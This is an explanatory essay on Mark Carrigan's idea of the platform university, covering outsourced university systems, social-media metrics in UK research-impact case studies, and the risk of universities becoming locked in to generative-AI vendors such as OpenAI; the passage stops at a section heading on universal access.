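# Mark Carrigan on the Platform University and Generative AI

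## What Carrigan means by the platform university

The term "platform university" refers to the combined change that digital platforms bring to a university's teaching, research, management and dealings with the public. The sociologist Mark Carrigan has used it since 2018, along with two scholars of higher education, Susan Robertson at Cambridge and Janja Komljenovic at Lancaster. By then, universities had moved much of their daily work, from email to course websites, onto systems run by outside firms. Carrigan argues that together these moves change the university itself, and that researchers who study them one at a time will miss that change. More recently he has extended the argument to generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or code on request.

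Carrigan trained as a philosopher and sociologist and received his doctorate from Warwick in 2014, according to the University of Manchester's *Personal profile*. He is now a Senior Lecturer in Education at Manchester and Associate Dean for Digital Education in its Faculty of Humanities. He says in *About Me* that he has written or edited twelve books. The most relevant here are *Social Media for Academics* (second edition, 2019), *The Public and Their Platforms* (2021, with Lambros Fatsis) and *Generative AI for Academics* (2024).

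### Where the term came from

In spring 2018, *Platform capitalism reading group at the University of Cambridge* (Carrigan, 2018) advertised a series of meetings at the Faculty of Education, where Carrigan then worked. Platform capitalism is the idea that firms such as Uber and Facebook, which profit by acting as intermediaries between other people and collecting data on what they do, belong to a new phase of capitalism. *Capitalism, Social Science and the Platform University* (Carrigan, 2018) announced a conference held on 13 and 14 December. In it, Carrigan observed that research on social media and the sharing economy was well ahead of research on platforms in universities, and he offered the "platform university" as a provocation to start discussion. Gary Hall had already applied the idea of platform capitalism to higher education in *The Uberfication of the University*, an early version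 of which appeared in the online magazine *Discover Society* in 2016.

In May 2019, the same magazine published a special issue from the conference. Its lead essay, Carrigan's *The Platform University* (2019), is the fullest early statement of the idea. Carrigan's *Capitalism, Social Science and the Platform University* (2019) called for papers for a second conference, to be held at Lancaster that November. According to Lancaster University's *Second Annual Conference Capitalism, Social Science and the Platform University*, the organisers moved it to March 2020, then postponed it until further notice because of a strike by the lecturers' union.

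### What counts as a platform

In the 2019 essay, Carrigan defines platforms as socio-technical systems that let users interact within specific parameters, while data from everything they do becomes a proprietary resource for the firm that runs the platform. A socio-technical system here means software together with the people and rules around it.

Carrigan's idea of a platform has three parts. First, users can interact only in the ways the designers have provided for, such as following, posting or reacting on a social network. Second, the system records everything they do, including things they would not think of as a contribution, such as what they open and when. Third, the firm owns the record. Carrigan says the firm may use it only to improve the service, or may use it for surveillance. He worries mostly about this ownership, since a noticeboard in a corridor also lets people interact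 within limits.

Two years later, Carrigan and the education researcher Katy Jordan expanded the definition in *Platforms and Institutions in the Post-Pandemic University* (2021). Besides generating data, platforms tend to be opaque. Users see figures such as follower counts, while the operator works with a much larger store of data that they can't see. Platforms also tend towards lock-in, where leaving is so hard that the supplier can worsen its terms. Staff spend time learning a system and come to think in its categories.

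The same paper made the term much broader. A room-booking service counts as a platform because it mediates between people who want rooms and people who allocate them. Moodle, the software for course websites, also counts, but many universities run it on their own servers and keep the data, so a platform no longer has to meet the clause about a firm's property.

Carrigan and Jordan define platformisation as the insertion of platforms as intermediaries into a process, which changes both the activity and the organisation around it. In *The Platformization of Science*, Chiarini and Silva Neto (2022) use a broader definition from the media scholars Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck, in which platforms' infrastructures, economic processes and forms of government penetrate whole sectors of life. Carrigan's definition is easier to apply to a single university, since one can ask whether a platform now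 mediates any particular process.

### Four areas of change

The first area the 2019 essay discusses is money. Venture capitalists have taken up the old project of modernising education and recast it as a job for private firms and their technology. Carrigan grants that universities are a small market compared with schools, but thinks the effect on them could still be enormous.

Carrigan also considers academic labour. Scholars had written a great deal about metrics, the numerical measures by which managers judge academic work, but far less about how platforms extend them. He mostly asks questions here, such as whether universities reward staff for being popular on social media and whether online visibility entrenches academia's existing inequalities. He returned to these questions with Fatsis and with Jordan, when he had more evidence.

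The third area is the tools used for everyday work. Carrigan borrows a remark from Jamie Woodcock, a researcher on digital labour, that the university itself is becoming more like a platform because it gives people access to journals, email and other resources from off campus. Universities were handing these services to Microsoft and Google just as staff, many of them on insecure contracts, began dealing with their employer mainly online. Staff also adopted their own tools to keep scattered projects going, and the result was what Carrigan calls "an infrastructural mess".

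In *Does Big Tech have too much power in the Post-Pandemic University?*, Carrigan (2022) described the pandemic switch to teaching through Zoom and Teams as building on a much longer reliance on outside systems. Measurements by Fiebig, Gürses and colleagues (2021) in *Heads in the Clouds* support this. They used records of domain-name lookups, the requests by which computers find the server behind an address, to trace which universities relied on outside hosts between January 2015 and June 2021. Over that period, the share of UK universities with a cloud-hosted system for running courses rose from 13% to 51%. The researchers found no pandemic jump in the use of Amazon, Google and Microsoft infrastructure, but they did find one in video calling.

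The fourth area concerns Carrigan's own discipline. Social scientists hoped that "big data" would free them from costly surveys, but firms hold the richest data and each scandal gives them another reason to restrict access. He fears that researchers will see only the parts of social reality that a particular data system records, and that those who want to see more will have to work for the companies.

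Carrigan claims as new only his insistence on considering these developments together. If teaching, research, performance management, outreach and recruitment are all changing, he argues, then the institution is changing, and specialists who watch the trees will not notice that the forest "is becoming increasingly weird".

As it stands, the argument shows only that these areas are changing at the same time, which they could do without forming one process. It needs links between them, and some exist. Carrigan and Jordan point to work by Ben Williamson, the 2018 keynote speaker, on the back-end infrastructure that connects platforms within universities. Fiebig and colleagues found that the cloud version of Blackboard, a leading course system, runs on Microsoft's servers, and that its rival Canvas runs on Amazon's. A university may buy from several education companies and still depend on the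 same two or three hosts.

### Neither an invasion nor an irresistible force

Carrigan warns in the essay against turning this into a story about technology firms attacking a defenceless institution. Following the sociologist Sasha Roseneil, he calls that attitude paranoia as opposed to criticality. University leaders welcome platforms, he argues, because they see them as a modernisation that will raise their standing and make them less dependent on "often recalcitrant academics". Academics welcome them too, because they fear falling behind. People who keep looking for enemies at the gate, a trope he takes from the social theorist Jana Bacevic, overlook their own part in what happens inside the university.

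"We might never see something that could be called the platform university", he concedes. He first used the phrase to raise questions and keep people alert to the extent of the change. By the middle of 2020, he and Jordan were using it as a forecast. They thought it likely that the post-pandemic university would be a platform university, in which dependence is ubiquitous, normal and planned for.

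The fullest defence of the middle position is Carrigan's *Why we need a post-digital approach to the platform university* (2022), most of which he reposted the following summer as *A postdigital approach to platforms in higher education*. He objects to treating technology as a side issue. Sociologists, for example, depend on voice recorders to interview as they do, but rarely discuss them when they discuss method. He also objects to treating technology as a "mega-force" (Filip Vostal's phrase) that people can only adapt to or pointlessly resist. "Postdigital" means thinking of digitalisation as something that has already happened, so that one can look at what people now do with it.

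Carrigan was at first sceptical of the word "postdigital", because some of its users equate it with disenchantment, and he saw little of that in the public backlash against technology firms. He argues that critics who think algorithms secretly decide elections are as enchanted by technology as the enthusiasts were, except that they see its power as harmful. He insists that academics have room to act together, which they would not have if technology secretly controlled events. In his words, the changes are "mediated by technological factors but not determined by them". His 2022 post mocks talk of "shadowy entities" behind the scenes, but his own 2019 essay describes "a shadowy apparatus of surveillance and control".

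### Two test cases

Suppose a university shuts down its own email server and moves everyone to Microsoft 365, a subscription bundle of email, documents and video calls. This fits the first two parts of the 2019 definition. Microsoft now sets the parameters, including the spam filter. Fiebig and colleagues point out that a university that outsources its email may also outsource the decision about which messages reach its staff. Data about this activity also accumulates on Microsoft's machines.

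Legally, the customer is the data controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and Microsoft is the processor acting on the customer's behalf, as the trade site PPC Land explains in *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*. Microsoft says it processes data on customers' documented instructions and also for its own business operations. The second purpose gives Microsoft some latitude, but much less than Carrigan's phrase "proprietary resource" suggests.

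The university loses control in other ways. In May 2026 Microsoft cut from six months to 30 days the notice it gives customers before a new AI subcontractor can handle their data. A supplier can also use its position without owning anything. Fiebig and colleagues recount that in 2020 Zoom stopped staff and students at New York University from using its service for a guest lecture on censorship by Zoom and other technology companies. The case therefore supports Carrigan's concern about dependence better than it supports his definition, which would be safer if it referred to an operator that holds the data rather than a firm that owns it.

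Brazil's Lattes Platform is a different kind of hard case for the definition, because it locks academics in although no firm runs it. The country's National Research Council, CNPq, set it up in 1999 as a single register of researchers' CVs. *Higher Education, Platforms and the Market of Symbolic Goods* (Azevedo and Barlete, 2019), from the same special issue as Carrigan's essay, describes a Lattes CV as a condition of almost any academic activity in Brazil. Chiarini and Silva Neto count 6.8 million CVs by 2020 and attribute the growth to network effects, since the more researchers register, the more funders rely on the register and the harder it becomes to stay out.

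Public ownership did not prevent private profit either. Apart from personal details, the Lattes data are open, and a company called Indeorum analyses them and sells the results to customers that include public agencies. Azevedo and Barlete call this "platform academic capitalism", in which the state pays for information that it gave away. Chiarini and Silva Neto report that Indeorum began as a start-up based at a federal university, which fits Carrigan's point about enemies at the gate. They worry instead about the drastic fall in CNPq's budget for Lattes, the platform's ageing technology, and the possibility of charging for the data, which the committee in charge has looked into. Carrigan's definition centres on a firm that extracts too much, so it does not cover a public owner that underfunds its platform.

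### Explanation or label

The sharpest criticism of the concept appeared alongside it, in Francis and Foster's (2019) *Thinking Critically and Realistically About the Platform University*. They complain that some writers on the subject promise fairer and more personal support for students, while others see surveillance everywhere. They call both camps "theoretically limited and empirically light". Francis and Foster had a stake in the debate because both worked in management at Northumbria University and were introducing a system there that uses data such as library visits to identify students who may need help, though they admit that the evidence for such systems is weak.

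Carrigan spends a good part of his essay warning against the second camp, so the charge of polarisation doesn't apply to him, but the charge of being empirically light does, at least in 2019. As a remedy, Francis and Foster recommend critical realism, a philosophy of social science that looks for the mechanisms beneath events. Carrigan himself is a joint coordinator of the Critical Realism Network.

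Carrigan and Jordan use an older theory from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, that organisations copy one another when their goals are unclear, to explain why universities take up social media in similar ways. This mechanism does explain the similarity, but it comes from a theory of organisations that they apply to platforms. In the 2022 post, Carrigan asks only that the postdigital approach give scattered fields a common object and some overlapping themes. I think the idea of the platform university is similarly modest. It groups trends and helps researchers see where to look for connections.

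In June 2021, 68% of UK universities and 53% of Dutch ones received their email through an outside cloud provider, compared with 8% in France and 2% in Germany. Course systems followed much the same pattern, with no cloud-hosted ones found in France or Germany, so the changes do seem to happen together, as Carrigan would expect. But the same firms were selling in all four countries, so their presence alone doesn't explain the difference. Fiebig and colleagues attribute it to how each country understands higher education and runs its universities. This fits Carrigan's remark that one cannot explain the changes "without understanding why the university is the way that it is". Even in Germany, more than half of universities were using Zoom by June 2021. Two thirds also had web addresses that pointed to BigBlueButton, a video system they can host, inspect and repair themselves.

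## Social media, metrics and academic work

Universities chose to move their email and course systems to outside firms, but academics mostly joined social media on their own initiative. In *The Public and Their Platforms*, Carrigan and Fatsis (2021) ask how this affects public sociology, which scholars do for or with people outside universities, for instance by writing in newspapers or working with a trade union. Parts of chapters 3 and 4 come from Carrigan's 2019 essay, and parts of chapters 4 and 5 from Fatsis's doctoral thesis at Sussex.

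### Why public sociology needed a theory of platforms

Most advice to academics treats social media as a way to get research "out there". Carrigan and Fatsis think this advice rests on the hopeful assumptions that a platform will carry research to a vast audience, that this will free academics from the ivory tower, and that people who receive the knowledge will use it to solve social problems.

In their view, that vast audience doesn't exist. A platform's users form separate networks, and its software selects what each of them sees, partly from what they reacted to before. Only a fraction of an academic's followers will see a given post, and as few as 1% may react to it. Firms that sell advertising also gain by limiting the reach of unpaid posts. A sociologist who wants to reach a public therefore needs to know how the platform works. The authors admit that they may be attacking a straw man,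 since they rely on webpages, blog posts and their own training sessions and did not survey the advice systematically.

Chapter 3 supplies the theory, arguing that platforms "negate human agency while remaining utterly dependent on it." A platform firm depends on its users to decide to join, bring their friends, respond to prompts to come back, make the content, sort it by reacting to it, and build careers on it. The firm needs people who think and care about things, yet its software treats them as data points whose behaviour it can predict and steer.

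In chapter 4, Carrigan and Fatsis argue that academics' training leads them to overrate their publications, their expertise and the power of knowledge to change anything. Academics expect deference and are unprepared when the people they write about answer back. This happened to Carrigan when he studied asexual people, who had found one another online and read, discussed and sometimes criticised the research about them. He and Fatsis see such responses as an opportunity. In chapter 5 they argue that gathering an audience around a shared cause can itself be a thin form of public sociology, so they don't object to academics seeking followers as such, but they worry about what happens when universities start counting those followers.

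### Healy's earlier version

The sociologist Kieran Healy anticipated some of this in *Public Sociology in the Age of Social Media* (2017), which argues that a few people used to do "public sociology" deliberately, whereas more and more sociologists now do "sociology in public" without setting out to. In 2012, for example, he posted a chart comparing deaths from assault in the United States with those in 23 other rich countries. He made it to find something out for himself, but journalists still return to it after mass shootings. Their attention helps the chart rank highly in Google searches, which brings it more readers and links.

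Healy also predicted that deans who came to see social media as a good thing would want to measure it, and then rank people by it. Carrigan and Fatsis quote this prediction and add an explanation of why platforms reward some kinds of visibility over others, and how those rewards could affect the way a university manages its staff. Healy's advice, mostly for individuals and disciplines, is to do ordinary work "slightly in public".

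Healy also says that social media "disintermediate" scholars and their publics, or remove the go-betweens. Carrigan and Fatsis, responding to enthusiasts in general, argue that the gatekeepers have changed their role but kept their power. Healy's own experience supports their view. About half a million people opened his most popular blog post, and far more of them came through Facebook than from any other source.

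### From impact to follower counts

The process that worries Carrigan and Fatsis has five steps, which they discuss in different places and with different degrees of confidence.

First, universities reward impact. The UK government steers research funding through a periodic audit called the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Since 2014, universities have had to submit case studies showing that their research has had effects outside academia. This requirement is the core of what people call the impact agenda. Carrigan and Jordan cite an estimate that a case study with the top grade brought in about £35,000 more than one a grade below. According to the book, funders promote social media in the name of impact, and universities now expect public engagement as part of the job.

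Second, academics look for visibility, which the book attributes to a competitive job market and the fear of being left behind. Publishers add to the pressure because they consider an author's existing audience when they commission books.

Social media platforms count followers, views and shares. Altmetrics extend this counting to scholarly publications by tracking how often social media posts, blogs and policy documents mention them. Several large journal publishers display these scores beside their articles. Altmetric scores start changing on the day of publication, whereas citations take years to build up.

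In the fourth and crucial step, managers take the counts as evidence of a scholar's worth. The authors mostly describe this as a risk. A university could track altmetric scores to judge influence, or treat a large following as a sign that someone can have impact. They say that some reports on research already use such numbers uncritically, but they don't claim that universities generally promote people on this basis.

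In the last step, academics adjust what they write and how they present themselves. The book argues that people in general compete over their place in a ranking once employers use it to judge them, but its most detailed evidence comes from online publishers. Staff at Upworthy wrote 25 headlines for every item so that software could find the one that drew the most clicks, and BuzzFeed sent its writers score cards. The idea that academics choose their topics or shape their findings in the same way is an inference. The education researcher Naomi Barnes gives it some support in her *Review of Mark Carrigan and Lambros Fatsis (2021)*, observing that some articles are now written for the reaction they can get on Twitter. She adds that many scholars avoid subjects they consider dangerous.

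Carrigan and Fatsis don't think everyone who watches their metrics is vain. A scholar who keeps checking a blog post's readership may simply be glad that somebody is reading it, after years of publishing articles that hardly anyone cited.

### What the impact case studies show

Carrigan and Jordan tested part of the fourth step on the case studies from the 2014 REF. They searched the 6,679 public case studies for 42 terms, mostly platform names, and then read a random sample of 100 of the matching ones. The search found at least one term in 1,675 case studies, or 25%. The share was 46% in the arts and humanities and 13% in the biological and medical sciences. It varied between universities, from 3% at Imperial College London to 37% at Manchester.

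These figures count how often universities mentioned social media, not how often they relied on it as proof. The second most common term was Google Scholar, which universities mainly used for ordinary citation counts. Only 233 case studies mentioned Twitter. Within the sample, the researchers found many kinds of use, including recruiting participants and archiving television coverage. They also found universities quoting views, likes and followers as though these showed impact, which they call naive. A summary that Carrigan (2021) posted on his blog says universities do this "consistently", but the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 did it.

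In *The changing nature of social media and research impact*, Carrigan, Jordan and Wyman repeated the exercise for the 2021 REF. The share of case studies that mentioned social media had risen to 46% (2,936 of 6,361).

| Disciplinary group | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 46.3% | 70.5% |
| Social sciences | 23.4% | 42.6% |
| Physical and mathematical sciences | 17.6% | 33.8% |
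| Biological and medical sciences | 13.1% | 36.4% |

The second search used a longer list of 64 terms, including Zoom and Spotify, but the added terms didn't produce the rise. By the paper's counts, they account for at most 156 case studies, and without them the share would still be about 44%.

Carrigan and colleagues are most persuasive on how to interpret the metrics. One case study reported that an article had attracted more than 10,000 reads and 130 Facebook shares. The REF defines impact as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia, and a read is none of these. YouTube counts a view whether someone watches a recorded lecture to inform a decision at work or leaves it playing in the background. It has also changed what it counts as a view, so two figures from the same REF period may measure different things.

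Nobody has shown that REF assessors reward social media metrics. Carrigan and Jordan compared the scores of submissions that mentioned social media with the scores of all submissions and found no difference. The test was rough, because the REF publishes results for each university's submission in a subject, not for single case studies. But an earlier study they cite found that highly rated case studies tended to have higher altmetric scores. Universities may well believe that the metrics help, and that belief is enough to keep them collecting the data.

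### Two researchers

Suppose two sociologists, Ana and Ben, publish equally good papers in the same month. Ana has 10,000 followers and Ben has 500. If 1% of their followers react to the post announcing each paper, Ana gets 100 reactions and Ben gets 5.

Suppose both followings grow by 2% a month. After three years Ana has about 20,400 followers and Ben about 1,020. She still has twenty times as many, but the gap between them has doubled, from 9,500 to nearly 19,400. Filtering can also increase the ratio. The software shows a post more widely once people react to it, so Ana's 100 reactions bring in strangers who never see Ben's post. If this raises her growth to 3% a month and lowers his to 1%, after three years she will have about 29,000 followers to his 715, or about forty times as many.

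I made up the growth rates, but the mechanism comes from the book's account of filtering. The university can then widen the gap, even though Ana's paper was no better than Ben's. Her department builds an impact case study around her because she has figures to put in it, and a publisher prefers her book proposal because she brings an audience. The case study and the book both bring her more followers.

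A single popular post won't let Ben catch up with Ana. Healy estimates that when a tweet by someone with a few thousand followers reaches 100,000 to 200,000 people, about 7,000 look more closely, 700 share it, 70 reply and 7 become followers, two or three of them bots. By the same estimate, Ana also gains little from any one post, and her lead grows only because she keeps posting.

### Who can afford to be visible

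Attention on social media also brings abuse. Carrigan and Fatsis acknowledge that white European men like themselves rarely attract it, while women, people of colour and queer, trans and disabled scholars often do. An academic may have few followers because their posts are dull or because abuse gave them good reason to stop posting, and a manager can't tell which from the follower count.

Barnes makes this point most forcefully. She calls the book a manifesto and finds its hope of freeing sociology from the market inspiring. But she asks how anyone would be paid to do public sociology without a university, and whether the vision is "an exercise in cruel optimism". She also warns that criticising universities online may build an established academic's reputation but end the career of someone still looking for a post. I think she is right, and her point applies to metrics too, since academics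 with permanent jobs can ignore their follower counts much more easily.

Rituparna Patgiri, in a *Book Review* (2021) for the LSE, welcomes the book as a timely and critical intervention when governments are questioning the value of the social sciences. She agrees that sociologists should treat the public as equals, but criticises the authors for neglecting regional differences, because a public sociology that works in the Global North may fail where people have less access to resources. The five steps above may not apply everywhere either, because the first depends on a British funding policy. Academics in a country without such a policy would feel less pressure to collect the numbers.

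### After Twitter

When the book appeared, Twitter was still the main place where academics met online, and many of the book's examples come from there. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X. Carrigan says in the abstract of a 2023 talk, *From social media to generative media* (Umeå University), that the purchase and Musk's mismanagement scattered academic audiences across several competing platforms. Jordan and Carrigan conclude in *Special Collection Editorial* (2024) that relying on corporate infrastructure for public scholarship is precarious.

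This supports the book's warning about dependence. An academic who had spent ten years building an audience on Twitter couldn't take it to another platform. But people did leave, which suggests that academics can leave a social media platform more easily than a university can leave its email or course system. The change also makes the fourth step harder, since a manager can't easily compare one scholar's followers on X with another's on Bluesky or LinkedIn.

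Citing online numbers never depended on Twitter alone, however. In the 2021 case studies, 1,023 mentioned blogs and 862 mentioned YouTube, against 522 for Twitter. Universities submitted the case studies by the end of March 2021, before Musk bought Twitter, so they can't show whether the practice has continued since Twitter's audience declined.

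## How generative AI deepens dependence on vendors

Carrigan expects universities to find generative AI much harder to give up than Twitter, which academics could leave when it got worse, though they lost their followers. Universities increasingly buy generative AI as enterprise AI, a service licensed for a whole institution, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu. Carrigan sets out the problem in a short open-access book, *The AI Crisis in Higher Education* (2026). In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) identifies the book's core danger as lock-in, where universities come to depend on AI and providers then raise prices and restrict capacity. According to Downes, Carrigan thinks universities are exposed to this because they lack the institutional capacity to respond to change.

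### The argument step by step

Pieced together from the book's diagnosis and Carrigan's posts of 2026, the argument runs:

1. Universities are building AI into their teaching, research and administration.
2. Today's prices and terms won't last.
3. The more work a university builds around one vendor's AI, the more it costs to leave.
4. Universities that are short of money bargain badly.
5. So vendors gain power over universities, and can charge more or offer less.

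Carrigan says that prices will change. In his 2026 post *AI in higher education is going to get worse*, he also expects AI labs to start "enshittifying" their models (slang for making a service worse once its users depend on it).

The premise that poor universities will sign worse contracts is an addition to what Carrigan says. He writes that financial pressure will shape how universities respond to AI, and that a rush to automate could lock in unreliable systems and cost more later. The conclusion could hold without that premise, since a rich university that can't leave its vendor also has to pay what the vendor charges, but a poor one has less money to spend on leaving.

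In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In*, Smith (2026) explains how leaving an AI vendor becomes harder over time. Once a university picks a vendor, staff design their work around the product, students learn with it, and people create custom assistants inside it. The university connects it to other systems, and eventually AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may act across those systems. A university that changes vendor then has to rebuild all of this.

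### Three trends and an autumn of falling shares

The first trend Carrigan describes in *The three structural trends shaping the AI crisis in higher education* (May 2026) is technological. People no longer have to spell out what they want so carefully, software firms are building automation into everything, and wearable AI blurs the boundary between person and machine. Carrigan thinks this leaves people less room to reflect on how they use AI. If so, a university could come to depend on AI without deciding to.

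Carrigan expects either that the AI investment bubble will burst, in anything from a "correction" to a systemic crisis, or that the big AI labs will list on the stock market. In both cases, investors will look harder at whether the firms make money, many firms will probably fail, and prices will change. He concludes that universities can't safely lock themselves in to a vendor until they know the new prices.

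The last trend is the financial crisis in UK higher education, which Carrigan expects to get worse, with little chance of a better funding settlement. Universities that sell degrees on the promise of a higher income will also struggle if degrees no longer lead to one.

By autumn, both halves of his forecast about the bubble had started to come true. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed to go public on 26 October (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, Fortune, 2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, The Next Web, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Carrigan had predicted this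 attention to business fundamentals.

I wouldn't give him too much credit for this, because a forecast that covers a mild correction, a systemic crisis and a stock market listing is hard to get wrong. The next step, a change in prices, is what matters to universities, and the early evidence on that goes against him. Two weeks after the sell-off, the University of California (UC) announced a deal with OpenAI for $1.2 million a year, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, counts more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff, so the price is about $2 a head. Carrigan could reply that a price this low can't last. The deal runs for only a year from 1 December, so UC will soon learn whether it does.

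### What the contracts cost

Universities are buying AI. *Global Higher Education LLM Landscape* (Bacsich, 2026) lists agreements for ChatGPT Edu, including one for all of Italy's public universities and a national programme in Estonia that reaches more than 30,000 people. Bacsich apparently compiled the list with an AI agent called Manus, and it needs checking, since it dates the announcement of one large American deal a year late. Smith adds the University of New South Wales in Sydney, which has more than 80,000 students and staff. In Britain, Oxford announced access for everyone in 2025, and several universities had begun similar programmes by July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Caution urged over blanket roll-out of AI to staff and students* (2026).

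The American deal is between OpenAI and California State University (CSU), a public system separate from UC. Local News Matters (2026) describes it as OpenAI's largest partnership with a higher education institution. CSU first paid $17 million for 18 months. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year, covering more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff. According to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*, CSU can cancel each year, and the new contract provides for 675,000 users, up from 500,000.

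| | First contract | Renewal | Renewal at double the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $11.3 million | $13 million | $26 million |
| Per student or employee (533,000) | $21 | $24 | $49 |
| Per user the contract allows (500,000, then 675,000) | $23 | $19 | $39 |
| Per activated account (about 250,000) | | $52 | $104 |

CSU's yearly bill rose by 15%, and its cost per person went up. OpenAI could say that it cut the price per user by 15%, but CSU has only about 533,000 people to give accounts to, so it gains little from the extra accounts.

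The last row uses a figure from *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026), which reports that about 47% of staff and students at CSU, OpenAI's biggest university customer, have activated their accounts. The figure also matters for the first premise. Although CSU has bought AI for everyone, it can't yet have built AI into everyone's work, because more than half haven't activated their accounts and some of the rest may hardly use theirs.

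### If the price doubled

If OpenAI doubles the price when the contract ends in 2029, CSU, which already faces millions of dollars in budget cuts, would have to find another $13 million a year. That would pay for 100 lecturers, assuming for illustration that each costs $130,000 a year in pay and benefits.

Now suppose that a rival offers an equally good service for the old price. Staying with OpenAI for three years would cost CSU an extra $39 million, so it should leave if moving costs less than that. In general, a vendor can charge up to the rival's price plus the cost of leaving, spread over the length of the contract:

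highest price per year = rival's price per year + (cost of leaving ÷ years)

If leaving would cost CSU $15 million, OpenAI could charge up to $18 million a year before CSU would save money by leaving. OpenAI could sustain the doubled price only if leaving would cost CSU at least $39 million.

CSU has 63,000 employees. If each of them lost two days' work, at about $300 a day, switching vendors would cost nearly $38 million, not counting the time needed to rebuild assistants. I doubt the cost would be that high yet, since staff who never activated their accounts have nothing to relearn. It will grow as people build more on the current product, and most of it won't appear in any budget because it is staff time.

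The evidence on bargaining is mixed. CSU signed its first contract without competitive bids, as Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports, and so gave up the chance to make vendors compete. Ambition seems a likelier reason for this than lack of money, since CSU's leaders wanted it to be the first AI-powered university system in the country and its chancellor boasted that nobody else was doing anything on this scale. The renewal, which CSU signed while short of money, has better terms than the premise would predict, with a fixed price and a yearly option to leave.

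UC pays less than a tenth as much per head as CSU, but the two deals are six months apart and may allow different amounts of use, so the difference may not mean that the richer system bargains better. UC's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, learned of the final decision an hour before the public announcement, according to a letter from Susannah Scott, who chairs the Senate's council. A university that doesn't consult the people who will use a product will find it hard to know what it needs from the contract.

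### Reasons to expect prices to fall

UC Davis, one of UC's ten campuses, had earlier renewed its own contract for ChatGPT Edu. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* gives the new price as $144 a year, down 40% from $240. The product had also improved, so the price for the same capability fell by more than 40%. This is the opposite of what the second premise predicts. However, the new contract introduced daily usage limits and a weekly allotment of credits, so it is a better deal for occasional users than for heavy users, who may reach those limits. Downes's summary of the book mentions a squeeze on capacity as well as price, and this contract limits capacity while lowering the price.

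Falling prices help a university that is content with last year's capability, since it can expect to pay less for it each year. Carrigan is worried about universities that want every student to have the newest models and so have to keep paying whatever those models cost.

Universities can also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use on their own machines. A piece in The EDU Ledger argues for running them on campus because it costs less in the long run and gives universities more control over sensitive data. It notes that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese open-weight models. California's community colleges and UC are both discussing whether to expand their own alternatives, according to LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), which appeared four days after UC announced its deal with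 OpenAI. Running a model takes hardware and skilled staff, but in the formula above, a cheap alternative lowers the most a vendor can charge, even if the university never uses it.

Other services make it easier to leave a vendor. Smith recommends that universities control a layer of software that handles identity, security and access to data, and connect different companies' models to it. The University of New South Wales says it is developing an environment with several models alongside its ChatGPT deployment. Such a setup would make it easy to replace the model, but an assistant built inside ChatGPT Edu would still have to be rebuilt.

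I think these alternatives weaken the prediction about prices more than the one about dependence. Lindebaum and Islam (2025), in *AI threatens universities' ability to bolster democracy*, describe a kind of dependence that changing suppliers would not end. They worry that universities will hand reasoning over to automated systems, replace judgement with statistical patterns, and end up unable to imagine research or teaching without AI. Reversing this would require the skills that people had lost. Their article is theoretical and includes no measurements, so it is hard to say how far this has gone. If they are right, a university that runs its own model on its own machines could be just as dependent as one that pays for ChatGPT.

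### When the vendor can't use the data

A licensed chatbot raises the same problem for Carrigan's 2019 definition of a platform as Microsoft 365 did, because the vendor may not own the data. UC's purchasing page, *OpenAI*, lists confidentiality protections for all customer data, including prompts and responses, among the benefits of its 2024 agreement. If a contract also bars the vendor from training its models on anything that staff and students type, the vendor can't treat that data as its own resource.

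Carrigan and Jordan's broader account does cover the chatbot, because it doesn't require the firm to own the data. The five-step argument doesn't require this either. A university with perfect confidentiality could still build so much on one product that it couldn't practically leave.

A good privacy clause might even speed up this dependence, since staff who trust a system will put more of their work into it. Stevens (2026), in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement*, acknowledged that people at the University of Colorado were worried about both privacy and corporate influence. A contract can settle most of the worry about privacy without reducing the worry about corporate influence.

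Smith gives an example of influence that doesn't depend on taking data. A university uses AI to identify students who may drop out, and a staff member decides whether to step in. If staff almost always accept the system's recommendations, it in effect determines which students get attention, although nobody decided that it should.

### Adoption without a contract

Staff can also make a university dependent on AI before it signs a contract. In December 2024, Carrigan commented on a controversial AI-assisted literature textbook at UCLA, in remarks he reposted as *Interview with Inside Higher Education about AI text books*. He worried that academics would hand over their tasks bit by bit until the job itself had changed, though he didn't see the replacement of professors as an immediate threat. Without clear professional norms, he warned, "human scholarship becomes increasingly confined to elite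 institutions", while financial pressure pushes the rest of the sector towards automation.

Suppose a lecturer with 150 essays to mark starts using a chatbot to draft the feedback, and saves a week. Her colleagues do the same. The department sees that everyone is coping and raises the number of essays to 200. Each lecturer made a sensible choice, but now none of them can stop using the chatbot without falling behind, even if it gets worse or the subscription doubles in price. Academics who already feel pressure from metrics have a similar reason to use it for their papers.

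This example is invented, and Carrigan's warning is a forecast about a division that may never appear. Elite universities are buying AI too, as Oxford's deal shows, so the division would depend on whether a university could afford to keep enough staff for AI use to remain optional, not on whether it used AI at all. That seems plausible to me, because the workload in the example rises only if the department needs it to.

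Individuals' use of AI also gives universities a reason to sign contracts. UC said it went ahead with the OpenAI deal because people across the university were already using AI, and the agreement let them do so on terms UC had negotiated. This is a reasonable response to unmanaged use, but it also turns individual habits into a commitment by the university.

### The dispute over universal access

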